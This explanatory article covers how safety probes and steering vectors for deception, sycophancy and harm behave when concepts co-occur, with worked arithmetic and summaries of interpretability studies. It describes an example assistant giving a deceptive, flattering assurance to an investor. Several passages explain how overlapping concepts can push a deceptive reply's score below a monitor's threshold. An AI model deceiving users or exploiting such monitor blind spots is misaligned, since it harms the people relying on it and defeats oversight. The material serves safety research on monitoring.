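# Do Safety Probes and Steering Vectors Still Work When Several Concepts Occur Together?

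## What are probes and steering vectors, and in what ways can concepts co-occur?

Probes and steering vectors are simple tools that work on a language model's internal numbers, which it computes as it reads and writes text. A probe turns these numbers into a score for a concept, such as deception. A steering vector changes the numbers while the model is running to make deception more or less likely in what it writes next. Researchers usually build and test either tool for one concept at a time, but even a two-sentence reply can mislead, flatter and endanger someone.

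Safety researchers want these tools partly because a model's own words are weak evidence of how it reached an answer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal reasoning, and they conclude that catching bad behaviour requires tools that look inside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says the purpose of such monitoring is to detect concerning behaviour and trigger an automated safeguard or a human review.

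A second language model could monitor the first, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of running a system if the two models are about equally capable. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Google has put such probes into versions of Gemini, its main language model, that the public uses, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually needs less data than further training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

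### One reply with three problems

Suppose an investor wrongly tells an assistant that the government guarantees a certain bond, and says they plan to borrow heavily and put their whole pension into it. The assistant answers, "You're right about the guarantee, and this is a brilliant plan." When asked about the bond neutrally, the same model correctly says that the government does not guarantee it.

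The reply is deceptive because it presents as true a claim that the model would otherwise reject. It is harmful because the investor may lose the pension. It is also sycophantic in two ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines "sycophantic agreement" as echoing a user's false claim when the model demonstrably has the right answer, and "sycophantic praise" as exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user's claim is correct. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) divides praise further by whether it concerns the person, the process or the outcome. Calling a plan brilliant fits outcome praise best.

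Some of these labels are easier to separate than others. The words "you're right" are both deceptive and sycophantic. But we could remove the compliment and keep the false assurance, and a false assurance about something trivial would not harm the investor.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. By the later layers, the vector at "brilliant" reflects the bond, the borrowed money and the rest of the conversation up to that word. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process for the next token.

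An activation, written h below, is the vector for one token at one layer. Braun studied Llama 2-7B-Chat, a fairly small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

Each layer reads the vector that reaches it, computes something, and adds the result back to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher can intervene by adding a vector halfway up the stack, where the later layers will read it along with everything else.

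### Building a direction from examples

Probes and steering vectors both rely on the idea that a model represents a concept, at least roughly, as a direction in its activation space. Braun distinguishes a weak version of this hypothesis, that some concepts are represented this way, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, but a deception probe requires only that deception be represented this way.

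To find the direction, researchers collect contrasting examples. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio take a true statement, such as one about Pluto's reclassification, and cut it off before the end. They put an instruction to be honest before one copy and an instruction to be deceptive before the other. They record activations only on the words of the statement, which are identical in both copies, because activations on the instruction would reveal which copy is which. In an example for sycophancy, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and one reply agrees while the other says it is in Kyrgyzstan.

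The simplest recipe is the difference of means:

w = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of examples have in common and leaves every difference between them, including differences the researcher never noticed. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used the simplest form, a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the difference over many pairs, which gives a cleaner estimate, and added the result to the residual stream.

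Logistic regression is the main alternative. It looks for weights w and a constant b such that

probability of the concept = σ(w · h + b)

fits the labels as well as possible, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w then points at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. It can differ a good deal from the difference of means. Picture two long, thin clouds of points lying side by side at a slant. The line between their centres may run partly along the clouds, so that the points overlap when projected onto it, while logistic regression can turn the direction until they separate.

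### Reading and writing

To read a concept, a probe takes the dot product of its direction with the activation:

score = w · h

That means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the honest examples average (1, 1) and the deceptive ones (3, 1), so w = (2, 0). The honest average then scores 2 and the deceptive average 6. If the investor reply has the activation (2.5, 4), it scores 5, which is closer to the deceptive average. A real reply has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. It might average the scores, use only the last token, or learn which tokens to weight.

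Steering writes to the activation:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, often the same difference of means, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative α pushes away from it. With v = (2, 0) and α = −1, the investor activation moves from (2.5, 4) to (0.5, 4), and its deception score drops from 5 to 1. With α = +1, the honest average moves exactly onto the deceptive average. Bajwa and Poesio scale all their vectors this way, so one unit of α always equals the gap between the class averages. A lower score only shows a change inside the model, so we still have to check the assistant's text to see whether it now tells the investor the truth.

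A deployed probe needs a threshold. Kramár and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a score above the threshold triggers a safeguard. To compare probes, researchers often prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three deceptive replies score 7, 5 and 3, and two honest ones score 4 and 1. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

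AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a shift in scores that causes false alarms in deployment. Suppose flattery adds 3 to the deception score of every flattering reply. The order among those replies stays the same, so the AUROC computed on them does too. But an honest, flattering reply that would have scored 2 now scores 5 and sets off an alarm with a threshold of 4.

Cosine similarity compares two directions with each other:

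cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (length of w × length of v)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, and it ignores their lengths. For example, the cosine similarity of (2, 0) and (1, 1) is about 0.71. If a deception direction and a sycophancy direction have a cosine similarity of 0, moving an activation along one leaves its score on the other unchanged at that layer. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the concept directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

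### Four kinds of co-occurrence

"Several concepts at once" can refer to four different situations, and it is easy to take evidence about one as evidence about another.

In the simplest case, one text contains two concepts. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a short example in which a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the reply calls the user brilliant and agrees. The reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. In the investor case, the deception probe already exists and does not change, but it may no longer give a sensible score when the deceptive sentence appears alongside a compliment and a dangerous plan.

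Concepts can also be correlated in the training data, which changes the probe itself before it scores any text. Suppose most of the deceptive examples contain flattery and most of the honest ones don't. The difference of means then mixes deception and flattery in unknown proportions. Such a probe might flag an honest answer like "Great question! No, nobody guarantees that bond." Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls the correlated concept a nuisance and describes the correlation with one number. At 0.9, nine in ten deceptive examples would contain flattery and nine in ten honest ones would not. At 0.5, flattery would carry no information about deception. Klein's own examples include restaurant reviews in which opinions of the food and of the service tend to go together.

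Even a single vector can cause side effects. Suppose a developer subtracts a sycophancy vector to stop the assistant from praising bad plans. This might stop the praise but also make the assistant refuse ordinary questions about bonds. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, call the behaviour a vector is meant to change the "source behaviour". The vector's effect on that behaviour is its self-effect, and its effects on all other behaviours are cross-effects, or side effects. Cross-effects can occur even if no text shows both behaviours, for example when the user asks a plain question that gives the assistant nothing to flatter.

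Then there is the developer who wants to fix the whole investor reply and applies several vectors together:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

with one vector each for deception, sycophancy and harm, and negative values of α. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, identifies the assumption behind this: that vectors extracted separately can simply be summed. Even the arithmetic gives some reason for care. If one vector is ten times as long as the others and all have the same α, the sum points almost entirely its way.

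One of these situations can cause another. If deception and flattery occur together in the examples used to build a steering vector, the vector will probably change both, so a correlation in the data becomes a side effect of steering. But the situations need different remedies and different tests. Balancing the training examples might fix a deception probe that also responds to flattery, but it would not guarantee that three well-made vectors work when combined. Testing a probe on mixed text requires examples of every combination of concepts, such as text that is deceptive but not flattering (a crossed test set), while testing a sum of vectors requires running the model with each vector alone and then with all of them.

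### Three senses of "works"

In the weakest sense, a probe or steering vector "works" if it still detects or steers the concept it was built for. A deception probe works in this sense if it ranks deceptive replies above honest ones even when both are flattering. A sycophancy vector works if it changes how often the assistant is sycophantic.

To be selective, the tool must also respond to, or change, only its target. Klein argues that good detection does not guarantee selectivity. Suppose a probe gives 1 point for deception and half a point for flattery. Every deceptive reply scores at least 1 and every honest reply at most 0.5, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But adding a compliment to an honest reply raises its score. A test that measures only detection would rate this probe the same as one that ignores flattery.

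For steering, Vennemeyer and colleagues measure selectivity by dividing the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in any other behaviour they track. They count that other change as at least one percentage point so that tiny values do not inflate the ratio. If sycophancy, the target, falls by 20 points and refusals rise by 5, the ratio is 4. The ratio depends on which behaviours the researcher tracks, because unmeasured side effects cannot lower it.

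*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison, scoring a vector and one built for a competing target on the same response. Any two such vectors split exactly into a shared part s, their average, and a specific part d, half their difference, so that one vector is s + d and the other is s − d. If both vectors raise the score for the first target equally, the first vector steers toward that target but is not specific to it.

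Two interventions are additive when their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Vectors always add exactly at the layer where a researcher inserts them, but the later layers are not linear, so the effects on behaviour may not add. Suppose a deception vector alone cuts false assurances to investors by 30 percentage points and a sycophancy vector alone cuts them by 10. If the effects were additive, using both would cut false assurances by 40 points. But if the assistant gave false assurances only 35% of the time to begin with, the rate could not fall by more than 35 points, and the shortfall would not be evidence of a fault in the vectors.

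*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) instead extracts an intervention for the joint target directly, then tests whether some combination of the single-target interventions can account for it. In the investor case, that would mean building one vector from replies that are both honest and unflattering, and comparing it with a mixture of an honesty vector and an anti-flattery vector. Additivity is also separate from selectivity. Two vectors with large side effects can add up predictably, side effects included, and two vectors that are selective on their own can still interfere when a developer applies them together.

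## Why would one concept disturb the reading of another?

A probe scores the whole activation, which holds everything the model represents at that token. In the investor reply, that includes the false assurance, the compliment, the danger and the topic of bonds. If the deception and flattery directions are not at right angles, a compliment changes the deception score even when nothing is deceptive.

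### Signal plus interference

The calculation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, in this form:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Each w is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of one concept, and each x is the strength of that concept in the text, where 0 means the concept is absent. Researchers use the hypothesis's name for several different claims. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that each concept has its own direction from the claim that representations add and scale. The calculation requires both claims to hold. For example, the activation for a deceptive, flattering reply has to be roughly a deceptive part plus a flattering part.

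To read concept 1 with its own direction, take the dot product of both sides with w₁. Because all the directions have length 1, w₁ · w₁ is 1 and every other dot product is a cosine similarity:

score = w₁ · h ≈ x₁ + x₂cos(w₁, w₂) + … + xₙcos(w₁, wₙ)

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Each companion concept contributes its strength times its overlap with the target. This contribution can be negative. A companion with an overlap of −0.5 would halve the score of a deceptive reply and might hide it from a monitor.

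### Many small overlaps and two large ones

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the Llama activations that Braun studied, are almost perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts are active at full strength. Some push the deception score up and others push it down, so they mostly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of their number:

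√100 × 0.016 ≈ 0.16

Honest replies would then score around 0 and deceptive ones around 1, each give or take 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand replies. About 4,096 unrelated concepts would have to be present at full strength to make the noise as large as the signal.

This depends on the cancelling. If the same 100 overlaps were all positive, they would add up to 1.6.

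Two closely related concepts can distort the reading nearly as much. Suppose flattery and harm each overlap deception by 0.5. An honest reply that flatters the investor and discusses a dangerous plan scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A deceptive reply with neither flattery nor harm also scores 1.0, so no threshold can separate the two replies.

An ordinary test could easily miss this. Suppose a test has one reply for each of the eight combinations of deception, flattery and harm. The four deceptive replies score 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and the four honest ones score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When each deceptive reply is compared with each honest one, the deceptive reply scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs and ties in the other, for an AUROC of 0.97. But if every deceptive reply had neither flattery nor harm and every honest one had both, the AUROC would be 0.5.

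### Reading around an overlap

A developer who knows the overlap can choose a better reading direction. Take just deception (w₁) and flattery (w₂), with a cosine of 0.5. The aim is a direction r = aw₁ + bw₂ that scores 1 on deception and 0 on flattery:

r · w₁ = a + 0.5b = 1

r · w₂ = 0.5a + b = 0

The second equation gives a = −2b. Putting that into the first gives b = −2/3 and a = 4/3, so

r = (4/3)w₁ − (2/3)w₂

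| Reply | Score with w₁ | Score with r |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, unflattering | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, flattering | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deceptive, unflattering | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, flattering | 1.5 | 1 |

The correction makes the reading noisier. The length of r is √(4/3), or about 1.15, so r picks up about 15% more noise from everything else in the activation, assuming that noise is equally strong in all directions. For two concepts with cosine c, the noise grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), which stays close to 1 for small overlaps and rises steeply as the directions converge. The developer also has to know w₂, so the correction only works for companion concepts that have already been identified.

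### Reading and writing need different directions

The vector r works well for reading deception but poorly for steering. Adding one unit of r adds 4/3 of w₁ and subtracts 2/3 of w₂, so it pushes toward deception but also away from flattery.

Suppose a developer wants to remove the deception from a reply that is both deceptive and flattering, with h = w₁ + w₂. Subtracting three quarters of r removes the deception but leaves 1.5w₂, so flattery increases by half. A plain flattery probe would not detect this change. Its score, w₂ · h, was 1.5 before the subtraction (1 from flattery and 0.5 from deception) and is still 1.5 afterwards, now all from flattery. Subtracting w₁ instead would have removed the deception and left flattery at 1.

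When concepts overlap, the direction that measures one concept without picking up the other differs from the direction that changes only that concept, so the choice between the two standard methods matters. In this simplified model, if flattery is equally common in the deceptive and honest examples, it cancels in the difference of means, which leaves w₁. That is the right steering vector for deception, but a probe that uses it still responds to flattery. Logistic regression on varied examples can come close to r, which works as a probe but is the wrong steering vector.

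Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for the last layer, where the model compares the activation with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. Their reading direction for male versus female comes from differences between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", and their writing direction comes from differences between the activations for two contexts, such as those beginning "She is the monarch" and "He is the monarch".

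Park and colleagues show that a writing direction must have a positive dot product with its own concept's reading direction and be perpendicular to the reading direction of every concept that can vary independently. The example above fits this rule, because the dot product of w₁ with r is 1 and w₁ is perpendicular to the clean reader for flattery, (4/3)w₂ − (2/3)w₁. When they added the male-to-female writing direction in Llama 2, the odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" barely moved.

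The same paper points out that multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the word vectors to compensate, can change the cosines between a model's concepts while leaving its predictions exactly the same. Training therefore does not determine which angles are meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

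Park and colleagues measure angles in a way that should make independently varying concepts perpendicular, and most pairs of their 27 concepts are nearly perpendicular by this measure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum critique, objects that the measure gives this result almost everywhere, even where it should not. If that is right, near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

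*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, calls adding a probe's direction to an activation a "type mismatch", because a probe measures activations and is not a displacement of them. It also makes the earlier account more precise by noting that keeping the odds between two words fixed does not keep their probabilities fixed, since all words share the same total probability. The paper's proposed replacement for adding the probe's direction recalculates the steering step as the activation moves, so there is no single writing direction for all inputs. Both papers concern the last layer and leave the middle layers, where most steering happens, to future work.

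### Why models let concepts overlap

A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are almost perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. In superposition, a model represents concepts along these almost perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. One experiment used five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the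 features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

The overlap does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. When only one feature is active, it causes small false readings of the others, which the network can remove by subtracting a constant and setting anything negative to zero.

That protection fails when features occur together. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so one active neighbour gives an absent feature a false reading of 0.31, which can be removed by subtracting 0.31. Two active neighbours give it a false reading of 0.62, and the same subtraction leaves 0.31. Opposite pairs are worse, because two equally strong features cancel and leave the same activation as if neither were present.

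The amount that an overlap between two concepts' directions adds to the model's training loss depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose deception and flattery each appear in 1% of texts. If they were independent, both would appear in one text in 10,000, and the overlap would add very little to the loss. If half of all deceptive texts also contain flattery, both appear in one text in 200. A safety team that tests a probe on flattering lies tests it only on cases that were rare when the model learned its directions.

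A linear probe is also more vulnerable to interference from other concepts than the network itself. The network's later layers can filter out small false readings for each concept separately, while the probe only compares the raw dot product with a single threshold.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Three years later, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) were still using toy models to study a related problem in the connections between features. They had come to see this problem as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to explaining one output. The uncertainty affects the explanation of why a trained network would have overlapping directions, but not the arithmetic of interference, which follows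 from the sum.

### When overlap helps the model

In the experiments with two dimensions, each feature appeared independently of the others, and the network did best by keeping harmful overlaps small. Words in real text are not independent. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network to compress and rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia.

The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped. Because "December" is evidence for "Christmas", its interference moved the reconstruction of "Christmas" toward the correct value. On its own, "Christmas" produced a reading of only about 0.2, when the correct value was 1. The network could barely recover "Beatles" and the band members' surnames from those words alone, but with the surrounding words it explained more than half of their variance. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles"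 in 81% of the passages containing it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that two concepts always occur together and the model gives both the same vector, with a squared length of 0.5. Each concept then adds 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are 1 whenever the pair appears. Sharing a vector takes one dimension instead of the two that separate directions would take, and half the total squared length. The shorter length matters because many models are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. But if only one of the concepts appears, both readings are 0.5, and there is no way to tell from the activation which one it was.

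Prieto and colleagues note that the interference lines up less well with the signal when the correlations in test data differ from those in training. This is a problem for safety monitoring. If most of the lies in a model's training text came with flattery, flattery may help the model represent a typical lie, but the same overlap between the two concepts could weaken its representation of a blunt lie and add a slight deception signal to its representation of an honest compliment.

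The same mechanism produced clusters of related words, such as sports terms or names. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, weakened with 800, and came back when the researchers added weight decay. Clusters also appeared among words that the network reconstructed poorly, so finding a concept near related ones does not show that the model can tell them apart.

These networks are very different from a chatbot. The researchers also found clusters in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which is closer to the original exercise than to predicting the next word. Deception, unlike the words in these experiments, can't be identified by checking whether it appears in a passage. The experiments show that compressing correlated data is enough to make related concepts overlap, but not how much of the overlap in a large model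 arises this way.

### Accident or meaning?

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) name the two causes in *Spectral Superposition*. Incidental interference affects unrelated concepts that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference affects concepts that share dimensions because they are related, such as the days of the week.

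Accidental overlap should cause little trouble in ordinary text, because the concepts involved seldom occur together. Overlap in meaning is a bigger concern for safety probes, because related concepts are more likely to appear in the same reply. A probe's response to a related concept is also harder to call a mistake. Sycophantic agreement is itself deceptive, so a deception probe should respond to it, though it should not respond to sincere praise. Removing accidental overlap leaves the target concept intact, but removing overlap in meaning may remove part of what the probe is supposed to detect.

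Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how much concept vectors overlap in language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two other models wrote roughly two million short stories covering 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. The stories in each pair share a setup and cast but show opposite sides of the concept. A concept's vector is the difference between the model's mean activation over 1,000 stories for one side and its mean over 1,000 for the other.

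In the model Qwen3-8B, whose activations also have 4,096 numbers, the warmth vector has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 vectors, about ten times the typical overlap between random directions. Its cosine is 0.850 with care versus harm and 0.943 with empathy versus indifference. By the formula for the noise in a clean reading, removing the influence of a concept with the median cosine from a warmth probe would increase the noise by about 1%. Removing the influence of care versus harm would increase it by 90%, and removing that of empathy versus indifference would triple it.

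Measurement error does not explain these overlaps. Two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate halves of the stories, have a cosine similarity above 0.99, and every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour is more than 2.4 times the estimated error. The warmth and empathy vectors are therefore distinct, even though they would give most texts similar scores.

The 1,036 concept vectors overlap even though 4,096 dimensions could hold them all at right angles, so a simple shortage of room doesn't explain the overlap either (though the model has many other things to represent). Six directions account for 64% of the vectors' total squared length. The largest runs roughly from good to bad, with trust and collaboration toward one end and exploitation toward the other. As a check, Scherbakov and colleagues built a separate direction from five-star and one-star Amazon reviews, and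 it had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept vector. Many of these vectors therefore probably respond in part to whether a text is pleasant, so a compliment might even lower a deception probe's score.

The pattern of overlaps is also nearly the same across models. For each concept, the researchers ranked its cosines with all the others and compared the rankings across three model families. The median correlation was 0.987. Accidental packing should not produce such close agreement, since separately trained models would be unlikely to overlap the same unrelated concepts. The agreement probably comes from something the models share, either the relations between the concepts or the stories that the researchers used to measure them.

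The stories are a serious possibility. A character who is warm in a story is likely to be caring too, even if the writer was only asked for warmth. Suppose the model's own directions for warmth and care are exactly perpendicular. If warm stories contain half a unit of care for every unit of warmth, and caring stories contain half a unit of warmth for every unit of care, the two difference-of-means vectors are

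v₁ = w₁ + 0.5w₂ and v₂ = 0.5w₁ + w₂

The two vectors have a dot product of 1 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. That is close to the measured 0.850, even though the model's own directions here do not overlap. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score on one of their vectors may come from a nearby or correlated direction. We also cannot tell from the cosine between two such vectors whether the mixing happened in the model or in the examples.

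## What does a probe learn when two concepts are correlated in its training data?

If most of the lies in a training set also flatter the user, a probe trained on it will probably respond to both deception and flattery. The usual accuracy test can't measure how much the probe responds to each.

### Why a perfect score settles so little

The probe that gives 1 point for deception and half a point for flattery, described earlier, is one case of a general argument by Klein. Let T be 1 for a reply with the target concept and 0 for a reply without it, and let N do the same for a companion concept. Compare two probes with these scores:

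s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

Both have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when the companion does.

If deception is the target, sycophantic praise is the companion and α = 0.9, a blunt lie scores 1 under s₂ and an honest compliment scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.95 separates them, but real scores are noisy, and a little noise would push some across the threshold.

When there is noise, an ordinary test can even favour the worse probe, because test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and have the same correlations. If lies in that source tend to be flattering, flattery is evidence of a lie, and a probe that uses it will score better than one that doesn't.

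### How the companion gets in

For the difference of means, the size of the problem follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an activation is Tu + Nv plus unrelated content, where u is the target's contribution and v is the companion's. If ρ is Klein's correlation number, the average of N is ρ among examples with the target and 1 − ρ among the rest, so

difference of means = u + (2ρ − 1)v

At ρ = 0.5, the probe contains none of the companion's vector v. It contains 0.4v at ρ = 0.7 and 0.8v at ρ = 0.9. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, then at ρ = 0.9 adding the companion changes the score 0.8 times as much as adding the target. Klein simulated this case with artificial activations and found a ratio of about 0.75 for both logistic regression and the difference of means.

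Logistic regression may use the companion even when the target is enough to classify every example. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a closely related method often does so even under ideal conditions, where the target and the companion occupy separate parts of the activation and the target's part alone separates the training examples perfectly. Their classifier chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on separable data without a penalty on large weights.

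An example shows why this goes wrong. Give each reply a deception value and a flattery value:

| Training reply | Deception | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Mild lie | 1 | 1 |
| Blatant lie | 3 | −1 |
| Barely honest reply | −1 | −1 |
| Plainly honest reply | −3 | 1 |

A probe that measures only deception classifies all four replies correctly, and the nearest ones are 1 unit from its boundary. If its direction is turned towards flattery by an angle θ, the mild lie is cos θ + sin θ from the boundary. This distance increases at small angles, because the sine grows in proportion to the angle while the cosine hardly falls. The blatant lie gets closer to the boundary, but it starts farther away. The distance to the nearest replies is greatest at 45 degrees, where all four are 1.41 units from the boundary.

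The resulting probe gives flattery and deception equal weight, so a mild lie told without flattery (deception 1, flattery −1) scores exactly 0, on the boundary. The probe weights flattery this way even if the four kinds of reply are equally common, in which case flattery and deception are uncorrelated in this training set. Balancing the overall totals may not be enough, because a companion concept only has to match the labels among the examples nearest the boundary to affect the probe.

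Ordinary data seem to contain many features that accompany a concept and can help a probe detect it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image network to detect 148 concepts, such as horses. For each concept, they collected pictures without it that the probe wrongly flagged, then trained a second probe with those pictures as its only positive examples. The second probes were right 74% of the time on correctly labelled test images, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the normal probes were probably relying on much of the same background.

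### Changing only the companion

Klein studied the problem in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of concepts. In restaurant reviews, the target was the opinion of the service and the companion was the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the companion was gender. The other two pairs used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The companion was negation in one pair and use of the first person in the other.

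For each pair, Klein resampled the training data to correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and fitted 70 standard probes, varying the layer, the method and its settings. Besides AUROC, the study used three measures:

- Leakage is how well the score predicts the companion among examples that all have the target, or all lack it. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5, averaged over the two groups.
- The conflict test is the AUROC for the target on examples with exactly one of the two concepts. For deception and flattery, it would compare blunt lies with honest compliments.
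- The companion-only shift is the average change in score when an edit changes only the companion, divided by the gap between the average scores with and without the target. A shift of 1 means that changing the companion moves the score as much as changing the target.

The noiseless score T + αN shows how these measures differ. Its leakage is 0.5, the maximum, however small α is, yet it passes the conflict test perfectly. Only the companion-only shift, which equals α, measures the size of the dependence. A perfect score on the conflict test also doesn't show that a probe detects the target, because a probe that detects only the absence of the companion gets the same score.

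Measuring the shift requires edits that change only one concept. Crowd workers had already rewritten the restaurant reviews this way. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In the Amazon reviews, it made small changes such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Klein kept an edit only if two language models judged that the target had not changed, and compared the results with those from placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms.

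At a correlation of 0.9, probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's had these companion-only shifts:

| Target and companion | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment and first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

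In Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food could move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Of the 70 occupation probes, 65 were equivalent in accuracy to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Across the pairs and models, the rank correlation between AUROC and companion-only shift ran from −0.61 to +0.38, so picking the most accurate probe does not reliably give a selective one.

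Checking that a probe responds to its target also doesn't show whether it responds to the correlated concept. Every restaurant probe with near-best accuracy responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, whether or not it also responded to the food. The conflict test did expose the problem. In Qwen, restaurant probes with AUROCs within 0.01 of the best (0.966) scored between 0.44 and 0.69 on this test, so some did worse than guessing.

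The restaurant figures are the least certain because both judges accepted only 41% of those edits, which left 86. This filtering doesn't seem to have caused the effect, though, since the shifts were larger when Klein included every edit.

A companion concept can affect a probe even if it has no natural connection to the target, as long as the two are correlated in the training set. The first person is about equally common in natural positive and negative reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. But when each was artificially correlated with sentiment to the same degree, first person changed the sentiment score more than negation did. A deception probe could pick up formatting or reply length in the same way.

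### Decorrelating the data

The most direct fix is to collect training examples in which the companion concept is equally common with and without the target. In Qwen, the shifts of near-best restaurant probes fell from 0.46 to 0.89 at a correlation of 0.9, to 0.15 to 0.54 at 0.7, and to 0.02 to 0.28 at 0.5, which means no correlation on Klein's scale. For the other three pairs, decorrelated training brought the average shift within 0.08 of zero in both models. A weak correlation may be tolerable. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that probes held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no correlation.

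The best AUROC on restaurant reviews fell from 0.966 to 0.924 as the correlation between opinions of the food and of the service disappeared. Klein always tested on data with the same correlation as the training data, so the fall shows how much the opinion of the food had helped the probes predict the opinion of the service. It doesn't mean the probes got worse at reading opinions of the service.

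An average shift near zero can also hide errors that cancel. On restaurant reviews in Qwen, the median probe trained on decorrelated data had an average shift of 0.07, but the typical single change, ignoring its sign, was 0.25. A monitor scores one reply at a time, so the second number is more relevant to false alarms.

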